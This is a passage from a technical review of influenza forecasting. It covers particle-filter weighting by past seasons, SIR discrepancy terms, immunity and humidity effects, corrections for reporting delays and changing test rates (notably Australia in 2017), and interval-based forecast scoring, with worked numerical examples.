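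The second scheme favours particles close to the historical mean $m_k$, using a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a multiple of the historical one, $s_k$:

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(z_k - m_k)^2}{2 \alpha^2 s_k^2}\right)$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how closely the forecast must follow the past, but it works in opposite directions in the two formulas. In the first, $\alpha = 0$ imposes no constraint and a large value imposes a strict one. In the second, a small value imposes a strict constraint and a very large value has almost no effect.

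The weights compound from week to week. Under the second scheme with $\alpha = 1$, a particle that stays two standard deviations above the historical mean for four weeks ends up with about one three-thousandth of the weight of a particle that stays at the mean. With $\alpha = 2$, it ends up with about one seventh of that weight. Whether the system can forecast an exceptional season therefore depends largely on $\alpha$.

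Andronico and colleagues used the 25 training seasons to choose $\alpha$ and the other settings and to obtain the weekly means and ranges. On the eight test seasons, they compared the two schemes with a standard particle filter, two ensemble Kalman filters and two statistical models. The first statistical model was a historical baseline, which draws each week's incidence from the distribution in the training seasons without using data from the current season. The second was a seasonal ARIMA model, a common time-series method that extrapolates from recent values and the same weeks of earlier years.

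The second scheme had the best average weighted interval score, the main measure of forecast error, on all six targets. This score penalises both wide intervals and misses, so lower is better. The scheme's score for peak timing was about a quarter of those of the three standard filters, and its score for peak size was about half that of the standard particle filter. It also ranked first on two other measures of accuracy.

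The modified filter improved forecasts most in the first weeks of the season, and its advantage shrank as the peak approached, as one would expect if data from past seasons was making up for missing data. The standard particle filter consistently forecast peaks that were too early and too low. The modified filter's median was much closer from the start, and the true values nearly always fell inside its 95% prediction intervals. It did worse than the standard filter only on the short-term targets in 2018–19.

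Few countries have 25 seasons of comparable data, so Andronico and colleagues repeated the exercise with random subsets of 3 to 20 training seasons. Three seasons were enough to beat the standard particle filter on both peak targets and on forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Four seasons were enough to beat it on forecasts two weeks ahead. Beyond ten seasons, the peak forecasts hardly improved, while the short-term forecasts improved a little.

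The method was tested on only eight seasons, and its weighting formulas are heuristics that do not follow from Bayes' rule. So although the prediction intervals had good coverage in those eight French winters, the method does not guarantee good coverage elsewhere.

### Learning the usual error of the SIR curve

Past seasons also show where the SIR model tends to go wrong. In *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy*, Osthus, Gattiker and colleagues (2017) fitted SIR curves to the national percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness in 16 seasons. Even the best-fitting curves were wrong at much the same times each year. They were too low at the start and end of the season and around its usual peaks, and too high in between.

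The most consistent error came at the end of December. In all 16 seasons, the percentage was higher that week than the week after, whether or not the epidemic had peaked. An SIR curve has only one peak, so it cannot reproduce this temporary bump. The exact cause is unknown, but a change in transmission over the holidays is one possible explanation.

A filter that cannot represent this bump will wrongly attribute it to other causes. Suppose the holidays raise one week's count in the example city by 20%. If the filter attributes the whole increase to faster growth, its estimate of daily growth rises from 0.10 to 0.126, and its estimate of the effective reproduction number rises from 1.26 to 1.33. The forecast peak also rises, just before the count drops back.

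Osthus and colleagues added the usual error to the model as a separate term, called a discrepancy. For season $j$ and week $t$, with $\pi$ the true percentage and $I$ the SIR model's infectious share, they write

$$\text{logit}(\pi_{j,t}) = \text{logit}(I_{j,t}) + \mu_t + \delta_{j,t}$$

The logit of a proportion $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Adding terms on this scale keeps the resulting proportion between 0% and 100%. The term $\mu_t$ is the error that all seasons share in week $t$, and $\delta_{j,t}$ is the remaining error specific to season $j$. If the SIR curve is at 3% and the shared discrepancy for the week is 0.2, the model's prediction is 3.6%.

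The model is hierarchical, so it estimates the shared and seasonal terms from all seasons together. Sharing limits the discrepancy term to patterns that recur, whereas a free term could fit any curve and would be useless for forecasting. Osthus and colleagues found that their model outperformed every model that had competed in the CDC's 2015–16 challenge.

The later US target, hospital admissions, has a much shorter history, because reporting became mandatory for all hospitals only in February 2022. Wadsworth and Niemi (2024), in *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy*, got around this by forecasting flu-like illness first, using data from 2010 onwards, and converting the result into admissions:

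$$H_w = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 x_w + \alpha_2 x_w^2 + \phi H_{w-1} + \varepsilon_w$$

Here $H_w$ is the number of admissions in week $w$, $x_w$ is the level of flu-like illness scaled by population, and $\varepsilon_w$ is noise. The long record gives the shape of the season, so the short record is needed only to estimate the conversion from flu-like illness to admissions.

For the 2023–24 season, Wadsworth and Niemi forecast admissions in 53 places over 29 weeks and outperformed all but one of 20 competing models. They tried 24 versions of their model, half with the discrepancy term. The term improved the average score of the best SIR version by about 3% and of a simpler SIR version by 10%, but it made almost no difference to some versions based on a different curve. In their simulations, it clearly improved forecasts made just before the Christmas week. They warn against assuming that the same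 version would perform best in another season.

### Measuring immunity before the season

A serological survey tests blood samples for antibodies against the circulating strains. Forecasters can use the results to estimate the susceptible fraction without relying on case counts.

In the example city, where the early growth rate is 0.10 per day, a survey showing that half the residents are susceptible would fix the forecast at 190,000 people infected in total. If the survey could be off by five percentage points in either direction, the total would lie between 171,000 and 209,000.

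The survey would not be enough to predict the height of the reported peak, because even a perfect survey would give the same result in the 2% city and the 8% city. Forecasting reports also requires the observation probability. Surveys before and after a past season can help estimate it, because they show how many people were infected that season, and dividing the season's reports by that number gives the share of infections reported.

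Public Health England had antibody survey data of this kind in the winter of 2017–18, when it ran four compartmental models side by side. *Forecasting the 2017/2018 seasonal influenza epidemic in England* (Birrell, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the models. One was based on daily GP consultations in five regions, one had a separate SIR epidemic for each of three strains, one was based on intensive-care admissions, and one combined several data sources. Only the strain-specific model used the antibody data.

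That model's forecasts were not noticeably steadier than the others'. In the first week of 2018 it forecast 365 influenza consultations per 100,000 people over the whole season. The forecast rose to 570 two weeks later and fell to 265 by week 12, and the three intervals did not overlap. The antibody data may not have caused this instability, because the model could not represent a low level of H1N1 without forecasting a larger H1N1 epidemic later. The four models also differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how the antibody survey affected the forecasts.

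In a better test, Birrell and colleagues also varied the assumed immunity directly. Estimates of the effective reproduction number barely changed. When they assumed more people were susceptible, $R_0$ fell in proportion, the estimated number of infections rose, and the estimated chance that an infection led to a consultation or admission fell. Forecasts made early in the season also had an earlier and higher peak.

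The change in the peak is a little surprising, since the exact trade-off described earlier would have left the forecast counts unchanged. Presumably the priors on other quantities kept the models from adjusting fully while data were scarce. Birrell and colleagues conclude that surveillance data alone cannot determine the initial susceptibility, and that better knowledge of it would be valuable.

A survey can be out of date by the time the epidemic starts. The English samples were taken before the autumn vaccination campaign, so a modeller still had to estimate how many people the vaccine had protected. This estimate was especially uncertain in 2017–18, when changes to the vaccine virus during production in eggs may have made the vaccine less effective against H3N2. Immunity also differs between age groups, which a national average doesn't show. *Why Was the 2009 Influenza Pandemic in England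 So Small?* combines case reports with antibody data and finds that many people, especially those over 45, were immune before the pandemic arrived. The autumn wave peaked in mid-November, surprisingly early given the predicted number of infections.

Few countries collect immunity data every year. *Seroprevalence of Protective Antibodies Against Influenza* reports on annual surveys from 2014 to 2019, the first included in Portugal's influenza surveillance. Guiomar, Pereira da Silva and colleagues propose that such surveys could give models yearly estimates of the susceptible population.

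### Cross-immunity and the infectious period

Immunity can shorten infections as well as reduce the number of susceptible people. If people who have had a related strain catch the new one but recover sooner, the average infectious period depends on the population's history as well as on the virus. A forecaster who carries over a fixed value for that period, as if it depended only on the virus, will miss the change.

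*Accounting for cross-immunity can improve forecast accuracy during influenza epidemics* (Sachak-Patwa, Byrne and Thompson, 2021) compares two models fitted to Japanese data from the 2009 pandemic. The first is an ordinary SEIR model in which everyone is alike. In the second, 31% of people have cross-immunity from earlier infections. These people are as likely as anyone else to be infected, but they are infectious for three days instead of seven and never appear in the case counts.

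With $\nu$ for the cross-immune share, and $1/\mu_I$ and $1/\mu_N$ for the infectious periods with and without cross-immunity, the basic reproduction number in the two-group model is

$$R_0 = \beta\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu_I} + \frac{1-\nu}{\mu_N}\right)$$

The values for Japan give an $R_0$ of 1.60. If the cross-immune share rose to 50% and nothing else changed, $R_0$ would fall to 1.39. The epidemic would infect about 50% of the modelled population instead of 64%, and reported cases would fall by more than 40%, because fewer of those infected would be ill enough to report.

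Sachak-Patwa, Byrne and Thompson then used the two-group model to simulate an epidemic of a related strain 25 years later. They forecast it with both models after 10, 20 and 30 weeks, treating only the transmission rate and the effective population size as unknown. With broad priors on these parameters, neither model forecast well until the peak had passed.

Priors based on the 2009 epidemic made the two-group model's early forecasts accurate, but not the ordinary model's. With narrow priors, the ordinary model wrongly predicted something like a repeat of 2009, and with wider ones its forecasts were too uncertain to be useful. They became accurate only after the peak, even though the team had supplied the exact latent period and the exact infectious period of people without cross-immunity.

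The test favored the two-group model, which had generated the data and was given the exact cross-immune share. A real forecaster would have to estimate that share, and real immunity varies in degree. The simulation still shows that parameters from an earlier epidemic can produce misleading forecasts when immunity has changed since. Sachak-Patwa and colleagues note that the ordinary model still predicted the epidemic's duration well from the first ten weeks of data.

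### Humidity

Influenza seems to spread more easily in dry air, and humidity follows a fairly regular yearly cycle, so a forecaster knows roughly what it will be next month. Zarebski and colleagues let the transmission rate in their Melbourne model vary with it:

$$\beta_t = \beta_1\left(1 + \beta_2\, AH(t)\right)$$

$AH(t)$ is absolute humidity, the mass of water vapour in a given volume of air, rescaled to run from −1 at its driest to 1 at its most humid. The prior for $\beta_2$ ran from −0.2 to 0, so humidity could change transmission by at most 20% in either direction. If the effective reproduction number were 1.26 at average humidity, the strongest effect would raise it to 1.51 on the driest day and lower it to 1.01 on the most humid.

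They tested the model on laboratory-confirmed cases from 2010 to 2015. Including humidity did not significantly improve the fit to completed seasons, but it did improve forecasts throughout the eight weeks before the peak, most of all about a month before it. A live forecaster would not have humidity readings for the coming weeks, so they also tried a sine wave with a yearly cycle. The sine wave improved forecasts made between five and two weeks before the peak, but worsened those made more than six weeks before it or in the final week.

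All versions tended to underestimate high counts. They also relied on the best observation settings for each season, which nobody knows while it is under way.

Including humidity improved forecasts only slightly in the United States. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017), in *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, made retrospective forecasts for 95 cities over ten seasons. One to four weeks ahead, including humidity made 3.8% more forecasts of the peak week accurate, and 4.4% more forecasts of the peak's size. The usual humidity for the date generally worked better than the observed humidity.

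That last result, together with the sine wave's partial success, suggests that some of the benefit comes from accounting for the time of year. A model with a yearly cycle predicts weaker transmission in spring, whatever the reason. Moss and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of the seasonal effect is due to humidity and how much to people's behaviour in cold weather. They used humidity averages from earlier years in their 2017 forecasts, and found that forecasts were best when the effect was modest.

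The approach is also harder to use in warmer places. According to *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, influenza can circulate for most of the year in subtropical regions, and its seasonality in the tropics is less well understood.

### When the season is unlike earlier ones

Priors based on past seasons help most early in an epidemic, when there is little data, but that is also when forecasters are least able to tell that the priors are wrong. The size of this risk cannot be judged from the published tests because the researchers excluded the most unusual seasons. Andronico and colleagues left out 2009–10, Osthus and colleagues left out 2008–09 and 2009–10, and Wadsworth and Niemi left out 2020–21 when fitting their model of flu-like illness.

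A season can be unusual without being a pandemic. If seasons vary independently around a stable pattern, the chance that the next one has a higher peak than all of the previous $n$ is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 4% with 25 past seasons and 25% with three. Three past seasons were enough to improve the average French forecast, but they are far too few to show how bad a season can get.

Andronico and colleagues recommend dropping the historical weights when an epidemic is likely to be radically different, as in a pandemic. They suggest tracking how closely the current epidemic resembles past ones to decide when to switch. Moss and colleagues consider allowing a wider range of epidemic sizes in the prior, but this also makes forecasts less certain in ordinary years.

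A severe influenza season in one hemisphere can be a warning for the other. After Australia's intense season, England's health service prepared for a bad winter in 2017–18, and England then had its most intense influenza season since 2010–11. But Moss and colleagues describe the relationship between the hemispheres as highly variable, so one success is weak support for building that relationship into a prior.

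A forecaster could also draw most simulations from past seasons and a few from broad priors, much as re-probing keeps a few simulations with many susceptible people. If the broad simulations start with 5% of the weight, and each new weekly count is ten times as probable under them as under the others, their share rises to 34% after one week and 84% after two.

This works only once the counts begin to distinguish the two groups. The counts in the 2% and 8% cities are almost the same for the first month, so the broad simulations would still have about 5% of the weight in week 4, and the median forecast would still follow past seasons.

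## When testing and reporting change during the season

Most of the systems described so far fix the observation probability before the season. This works if infected people see doctors and get tested about as often as in earlier years. In Australia in 2017 they did not, and forecasters had to correct the probability by hand while the epidemic was still growing.

### How much the observation probability changes

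To be counted, an infected person usually has to develop symptoms, seek healthcare and get a diagnosis that the surveillance system records. According to *Biases in Routine Influenza Surveillance Indicators Used to Monitor Infection Incidence*, the probability that an infection is counted is the product of the probabilities of these steps, and a change in care-seeking within a season distorts the apparent timing, size and sharpness of the peak.

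According to *Using a community based survey of healthcare seeking behavior*, 67.9% of adults with flu-like illness in Beijing consulted a doctor during the 2013–14 influenza epidemic, compared with 52.3% outside it. A rise from the lower rate to the higher one would increase consultations by 30% even if the number of infections stayed the same.

Testing habits also change over the years. Moss, Zarebski and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective forecasting of the 2010–2014 Melbourne influenza seasons using multiple surveillance systems*, found that laboratory-confirmed cases outside the influenza season rose by an average of 6.2 per week each year, which they attribute to more testing. They therefore re-estimated the background rate every year, but used one observation probability for all five seasons.

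The best value was 0.225%, or about one infection in 450. This again assumes that everyone was susceptible, so it is not a literal estimate. Forecasts were nearly as good anywhere between 0.125% and 0.3%, but got worse outside that range. The top of the range is only 2.4 times the bottom, so a fourfold error would put the value well outside it.

### Why the timing changes as well as the height

The example city with an observation probability of 8% has almost the same early counts as the one with 2%, but its peak comes two weeks later and is four times as high. The peak comes later because each report represents 12.5 infections instead of 50, so the epidemic uses up far fewer susceptible people for the same number of reports.

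By the end of week 8, the 8% city has reported about 2,200 cases. A forecaster who wrongly assumes 2% will misjudge how far the epidemic has progressed:

| | Assuming 2% | True value, 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Infections so far | 110,000 | 27,500 |
| Share of the initially susceptible infected | 22% | 5.5% |
| Effective reproduction number, down from 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| Peak | About now | In nearly three weeks |

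The forecaster predicts an imminent decline, but infections are still growing at about 0.07 per day. The 2% model would have needed an initial effective reproduction number of 1.53 to produce that growth after losing 22% of its susceptible people. Early counts would then have grown at 0.20 per day, twice as fast as they did. No constant transmission rate fits both the early and the late counts. A filter that lets the rate change can follow the counts by raising the rate every week, but its forecasts will tend to keep placing the peak in the near future.

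Weekly reports also stay above 100 for about a month longer in the 8% city than in the 2% city. They rise above that level two weeks earlier relative to the peak and take more than two weeks longer to fall back to it.

These calculations assume that the probability is wrong but constant. If it rises steadily during the season at a rate $h$, and infections grow at a rate $g$, reports grow at

$$g + h$$

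Suppose the probability in the example city starts at 2% and doubles every eight weeks, so that $h$ is 0.012 per day. A forecaster who assumes the probability is constant will estimate the effective reproduction number as 1.29 instead of 1.26, and forecast a peak of about 750 reports a week. Reports will actually peak at more than 1,300 a week, about three days after infections peak, because rising detection briefly outweighs the fall in new infections.

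### Melbourne in 2015

The Melbourne group first faced these problems in real time in 2015. *Epidemic forecasts as a tool for public health* (2017) describes the pilot, in which the modellers presented a forecast each week at the health department's surveillance meeting, then updated it based on the staff's opinions.

That year the department received a record number of case notifications, out of proportion to the intensity of the season. The volume delayed reporting and processing, so the latest counts were incomplete. Infected people were also more likely to be reported than before.

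Late reports lower the latest count and heavier reporting raises it, but the two errors do not necessarily cancel out in a forecast, because both can make an epidemic look closer to its peak than it is. An incomplete count looks like a slowdown, and heavier reporting makes the model's susceptible population shrink too quickly. When the modellers adjusted for both, their estimates of current activity and their forecasts improved.

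### Correcting for late reports

In 2016 and 2017, Moss and colleagues extended the forecasts to Sydney, Brisbane, the Gold Coast and Toowoomba. They ran them every Thursday, using counts for the week that had ended on the previous Sunday. Four days was not long enough for all the test results to arrive, so they added a correction:

1. Count how many cases the health department has added to the previous week's total since the last forecast.
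2. Assume that the newest week's total could rise by the same number.
3. Weight each simulation by the probability that its count falls anywhere between the reported total and this upper estimate.

Suppose the first total for one week is 200. A week later, that total has risen to 250, and the first total for the next week is 300. The final figure for the newer week could then be as high as 300 + 50 = 350.

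In Sydney, the first total for the week ending 31 July 2016 was 838. The previous week's total had just risen by 400, and adding that increase to 838 gave an upper estimate of 1,238. The final total was 1,191, so the first figure was 30% too low and the upper estimate was 4% too high.

A shortfall of 30% in the latest week has a large effect on the apparent growth rate. If the earlier counts are complete, it lowers the estimate by

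$$\frac{\ln(1{,}191/838)}{7} = 0.05 \text{ per day}$$

In the example city, this would lower the estimated growth rate from 0.10 to 0.05 per day and the effective reproduction number from 1.26 to 1.13.

Even with the correction, that week's Sydney forecast put the peak about two weeks too early, and its median was too low for most of the following weeks. Using a range may have contributed, because simulations that predicted counts well below the true one could still get a high weight. Moss and colleagues planned to use the upper estimate itself in later seasons to avoid this bias.

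Outside Melbourne, the upper estimates differed from the final totals by an average of 5% to 13%, depending on the city and year. In Melbourne, the average error was 31% in 2016 and 34% in 2017. Notifications took longer to arrive there. The method looks back only one week, so it works best when most late cases arrive within a week or two.

The method is also predictably biased, giving estimates that are too low when cases are rising and too high when they are falling. Suppose 30% of cases always arrive a week late and the true count doubles from 1,000 one week to 2,000 the next. The first total for the second week is 1,400, and the method adds the 300 late cases from the week before to get 1,700, which is 15% too low. If the count instead halves from 1,000 to 500, the method gives 350 + 300 = 650, which is 30% too high.

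Moss and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing the errors before and after each peak. They found a statistically significant difference in Sydney, the Gold Coast and Toowoomba in 2017, but not in the other epidemics they could test. Scaling the newest count by the proportional increase in the previous one would remove the bias in these two examples. This scaling would fail if the share of late cases changed, as can happen when laboratories get busy.

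A simpler approach is to leave out the incomplete weeks. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes live forecasts from the 2025 season. Because of reporting delays, the report of 1 August used influenza data only up to 19 July. Its 28-day forecast therefore began 13 days in the past and extended only 15 days beyond the date of the report. Leaving out recent data avoids the need to estimate cases that haven't been reported yet, but the forecaster learns about any change in the epidemic almost two weeks late.

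### The 2017 recalibration

Until the end of July 2017, the Australian forecasts predicted an influenza peak of about the usual size in early August. Moss and colleagues note that expert opinion agreed. But cases kept rising, and by the end of the season Sydney had reported 71,752 cases, up from 25,613 in 2016; Melbourne 37,739, up from 10,276; and Brisbane 13,365, up from 5,844.

Moss and colleagues had built their 2017 priors from the peaks of earlier seasons, but the 2017 epidemics were larger than any those priors allowed. During July and August the team realized that the weekly update could not correct the forecasts, so they multiplied the observation probability by four. They made the change two weeks before the peak in Sydney and the Gold Coast, three weeks before in Brisbane and Toowoomba, and five weeks before in Melbourne.

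They based the factor on weekly discussions with health department staff and their experience in 2015. They call it a coarse adjustment and write that they had no strong evidence against a threefold or fivefold increase instead.

A rough guess at the factor can be good enough to forecast the date of the peak, but not its height. In the example city, using a factor of five instead of three would delay the forecast peak by only five more days, but raise it from about 1,900 reports a week to 3,100.

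The recalibrated forecasts of the peak date were much more accurate than the original ones, except in Melbourne, where late reports were still a problem. All the 2017 forecasts underestimated the size of the peak.

The improvement users saw at the time was smaller than the published comparison suggests. Moss and colleagues reran the forecasts with the higher probability, including those for weeks before they made the change. The reruns show how well the model could have done with the right setting from the start, but a hospital in Sydney would have received the corrected forecast only two weeks before the peak. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters should ideally detect and correct such a problem earlier.

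They could not tell how much of the increase came from more infections, more severe illness or more testing. Not every city had data on the total number of tests, and such data can be hard to interpret. For example, if doctors start testing people with milder symptoms, the percentage of positive tests may fall while infections are rising.

### Measuring the change with Flutracking

Moss and colleagues later tried to replace the judgement behind the fourfold factor with a measurement. They used Flutracking, a weekly online survey in which volunteers in Australia and New Zealand report whether they have had a fever and cough. Those who were ill and sought health advice also report whether they were tested for influenza.

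In *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour to estimate the magnitude*, Brooks-Pollock, Tilston and colleagues (2011) had already used a similar survey to estimate the share of ill people in England who sought care during the 2009 pandemic. They used that share to estimate the number of cases from the number of consultations. Moss and colleagues wanted to do this every week and use the results in a forecast.

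In New South Wales, the state with the most participants, an average of 218 people were newly ill each week in 2017, and 14 of them reported a test. The average was five tests a week in Victoria, four in Queensland and two in Western Australia. Chance alone would make a weekly count of 14 vary by about a quarter, and a count of two by about 70%.

To reduce the noise, they pooled all the surveys since the start of the season. Let $T$ be the total number of tests so far and $N$ the total number of ill participants. The estimated probability that an ill participant is tested is

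$$q = \frac{a + T}{a + b + N}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ represent a prior based on the 2014 season. In New South Wales, this prior has about as much weight as 200 ill participants, so the new surveys outweigh it after about a week. The drawback of pooling is that the estimate lags when the testing rate changes. If 2% of ill participants are tested during the first ten weeks and 6% during the next ten, the estimate at the end is only about 4%, assuming similar numbers are ill each week.

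When $q$ was above its starting value $q_0$, the team adjusted the observation probability $p$ as follows:

$$p = p_0\left(1 + \kappa\,\frac{q - q_0}{q_0}\right)$$

The scaling factor $\kappa$ is the change in the general population relative to the change among participants. If $q$ doubles, $p$ doubles when $\kappa = 1$ and rises to 2.75 times its starting value when $\kappa = 1.75$. When $\kappa = 0$, the surveys have no effect on $p$. Decreases use a different formula so that $p$ stays above zero.

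The two groups might well behave differently. Flutracking overrepresents women, healthcare workers, vaccinated people and people with more education. Participants may also forget that they were tested, especially if nobody tells them the result.

The team chose $\kappa = 1.75$ because it gave the best forecasts for Sydney, Brisbane and Melbourne in 2014–2016. They measured performance by comparing the probabilities that the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts gave to the later counts. In those years the adjustment greatly improved the forecasts for Brisbane and Melbourne but made almost no difference in Sydney, where the surveys had shown no clear change in testing.

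They then applied the same value to 2017. Forecasts improved substantially in all three cities, for the current week and for the next two, four and six weeks. The improvement did not depend on tuning $\kappa$ precisely, since no other value would have done much better and $\kappa = 1$ would have given similar improvements.

The survey averages also give a rough check on the fourfold factor. In New South Wales, the share of ill participants who were tested rose from about 2% in 2014 to 6.4% in 2017. With $\kappa = 1.75$, this implies the observation probability in Sydney was about 4.7 times its starting value by the end of the season. Since the published averages are rounded to whole tests, the true figure could be from about 4 to 6. The estimate available in July was probably lower.

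The adjustment made forecasts for Perth worse in both 2014–2016 and 2017. Perth's data came only from the public laboratory, and hospitalised patients made up 40% to 60% of the cases. People that ill usually seek care whatever others do, so a change in testing among people with mild illness would barely affect the counts. The surveys also showed almost no change in testing in Western Australia from year to year, so the small changes that the team used to adjust the Perth forecasts may have been noise.

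The 2017 test was fair in that the team chose $\kappa$ using earlier seasons, but they left Perth out of that choice after seeing its results, and they used the final case counts, which no forecaster had during the season. They compared the adjusted forecasts with forecasts that made no allowance for changes in testing, so the study does not show that the surveys would have beaten the fourfold factor. The surveys' main advantage is probably speed. Moss and colleagues conclude that the surveys would have given them reason before the end of July to expect later and larger peaks, when both their forecasts and the experts still pointed to an ordinary season.

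### Constant and time-varying detection in Alberta

*The tale of two assumptions* (2025) compares two versions of an age-structured SIR model fitted to influenza cases in Alberta from 2016 to 2019. One version assumes that the surveillance system detects a constant share of infections, and the other lets this share change during the season.

Both versions fitted the completed seasons accurately. When the team gave them only part of a season, however, their forecasts differed significantly, and the version with time-varying detection predicted the peak date accurately four weeks ahead. A forecaster could not have chosen between the two assumptions by checking how well each version fitted past seasons.

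The two versions also gave different estimates of infections per detected case. In a talk on the same work, *Incorporating Health Seeking Behaviour in a Deterministic Model for Influenza*, Varughese reported that the total size of the epidemic differed even though the fits were comparable, and warned about assumptions that only appear to fit well.

To use time-varying detection in a live forecast, a forecaster has to know how detection will change in the coming weeks. An average from earlier seasons can represent the usual winter rise in testing, but it would not have predicted the exceptional rise in Australia in 2017. To predict a rise like that, a forecaster needs current information, such as the Flutracking surveys.

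The Alberta researchers now publish live forecasts from a model that includes trends in health behaviour. They say on the website *2025-2026 Respiratory Virus Projections for Alberta* (Information Research Lab, University of Alberta, 2026) that they update a forecast when new data diverge significantly from it. They published influenza forecasts on November 30, December 12 and January 10, and between updates they plotted new weekly counts against the latest forecast. Leaving the old forecast in place makes it easy to see when the counts move away from it, but the forecaster still has to decide how large a divergence is significant.

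### Signs that a forecast needs recalibration

The weekly update already responds to surprising counts, so forecasters need a good reason to override it. A run of counts on the same side of the prediction interval is one. If a 90% interval is accurate, one count in 20 should fall above it. Suppose a team forecasts one week ahead in five cities for 20 weeks. The chance of seeing two consecutive counts above the interval somewhere is roughly one in five, so this alone should not cause alarm. The chance of three in a row is only about 1%. (This assumes that errors in successive weeks are independent, which they may not be if reports are late.)

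Another warning sign is a predicted peak date that keeps changing while its interval stays narrow. In the 2010–2014 Melbourne forecasts, Moss and colleagues found that this usually meant either particle degeneracy or the lack of a clear epidemic signal. Forecasters should respond to degeneracy by restarting with different settings. If there is no clear signal, they should wait for more data, since changing the observation probability is unlikely to help.

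Moss and colleagues also suggest using the usual date of the peak as a guide. If the forecast peak moves away from the dates of past peaks, the forecaster would adjust the observation probability until they agree. In 2017 this would have increased the forecast size of the epidemics without anyone guessing a factor.

The rule gives only a rough factor, though. When early counts grow at 0.10 per day, delaying the forecast peak by 14 days while still matching those counts requires a fourfold increase in the observation probability. If past peak dates have a standard deviation of 10 days, the plausible delay ranges from 4 to 24 days and the factor from 1.5 to 11. The rule also works only if an unusual forecast peak date is a mistake. In a season that really peaks two weeks early, applying it would make the forecast peak four times too high.

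Direct evidence of a change in testing is therefore a much better reason to recalibrate. It might come from a survey, a new testing policy, the number of tests performed or health department staff who know that laboratories are overwhelmed. Hospital admissions can help too, because they depend less on how people with mild illness behave. If community cases triple while admissions hardly change, more testing is a likely explanation, but if both triple, the epidemic has probably grown or become more severe.

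A change in transmission can look like a change in testing. *Detecting changepoints in dynamical systems* models influenza in Ireland with a transmission rate that shifts at certain points in the season. It uses only samples from hospital inpatients, so changes in community testing are less likely to explain those shifts. The two kinds of change can also occur together. In *A Behaviour and Disease Model of Testing and Isolation* (2025), more testing can increase detected cases while reducing infections. A forecaster who then corrected only the observation probability would miss the fall in transmission.

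### Why the observation model comes first

Moss and colleagues would adjust the infection parameters last, partly because they had already given those parameters broad priors. The size of the 2017 season is another reason to adjust the observation model first.

With an effective reproduction number of 1.26, an epidemic infects 38% of the initially susceptible people. If the observation probability and the number of susceptible people stay the same, infecting every susceptible person would multiply the season's reports by only 2.6. Melbourne reported 3.7 times as many cases in 2017 as in 2016. Doubling the reports would require an effective reproduction number of 1.88, which would make counts double every two days early in the season. The median effective reproduction numbers for Melbourne's 2010–2014 seasons were between 1.1 and 1.35.

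Higher transmission alone therefore cannot explain an increase on that scale. More people may also have been susceptible than in earlier years, which would raise the forecast counts just as a higher observation probability does. The fourfold factor could therefore produce accurate forecasts even if testing rose less than fourfold, so it does not measure the increase in testing.

A hospital will need many more beds if the extra reports come from more infections, but it may not if they come from more testing of mild cases.

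### Avoiding noise and hindsight

Forecasters should not recalibrate in response to a single week's count. In Melbourne, where the corrected counts were still off by about a third on average, a surprising count could easily result from late reports. Waiting another week or two delays recalibration, but a large change to the observation probability moves the forecast peak by days or weeks, and users may have to change their plans again if the new value proves wrong.

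It also helps to include several observation probabilities from the start. Suppose a forecaster in the 8% city gives 10% of the weight to simulations with the correct probability and the rest to simulations with 2%, and all the simulations have the right growth rate. With the noise setting that worked best in the Google-based Melbourne study, the correct group's share rises to about 21% after week 7 and 70% after week 8, nearly three weeks before the peak. The forecaster doesn't have to intervene or choose a factor. In practice the growth rate is uncertain too, so the shift would probably be slower.

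Hindsight is hard to exclude from retrospective tests. When Moss and colleagues applied their method to the 2009 pandemic in Melbourne, the laboratory data first peaked at 1,025 cases at the end of May, when doctors were authorised to test everyone with suspected influenza. From June, the authorities recommended testing only people who were more seriously ill or in risk groups, and a second peak of 533 cases followed on June 21. The team assumed that the June peak was the real one and divided the counts for three earlier weeks by four, because the resulting curve looked reasonable.

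With those corrected counts, the model predicted the June peak four weeks ahead. But a forecaster in early June could not have seen the whole curve, and Moss and colleagues say it is unclear how to make such a correction during an outbreak. They predicted the peak three weeks ahead using unadjusted counts of flu-like illness reported by GPs and home-visiting doctors, which did not depend on laboratory testing.

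To test a recalibration fairly, a team should choose its rule using earlier seasons, as the Flutracking study did with $\kappa$, and save each week's data as they stood at the time. It should keep running the old settings alongside the new ones and compare only the forecasts issued after the change. Otherwise the comparison credits the new settings with predicting counts that led the team to choose them.

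## How accurate the forecasts are at different points in the season

Most forecasts are more accurate for next week than for next month, and they tend to fail when an epidemic is growing fast or about to change direction. To measure this, evaluators need a score that accounts for prediction intervals and a simple baseline to compare each forecast with.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is the weighted interval score (WIS). Fiandrino, Bizzotto and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative forecasting of influenza-like illness in Italy*, start from the score of a single prediction interval. If the interval runs from $l$ to $u$ and the observed count is $y$, the score is

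$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance of } y \text{ outside the interval})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the stated probability of a miss, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval. If the count falls inside the interval, the score is just the interval's width. Each case by which the count falls outside adds 20 points for a 90% interval and 4 points for a 50% interval.

The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median forecast $m$:

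$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Evaluators normally use 11 intervals, but this example uses two. In the 2% city, the count was 255 in week 6 and 405 in week 7. The table shows the scores of two invented forecasts for week 7, both made at the end of week 6. One comes from a model and the other from a no-change baseline, which uses the latest count as its median.

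| | Model | No-change baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 380 | 255 |
| 50% interval | 330–440 | 220–290 |
| 90% interval | 250–560 | 150–360 |
| Half the median's error | 12.5 | 75 |
| 50% interval score × 0.25 | 27.5 | 132.5 |
| 90% interval score × 0.05 | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 22 | 105 |

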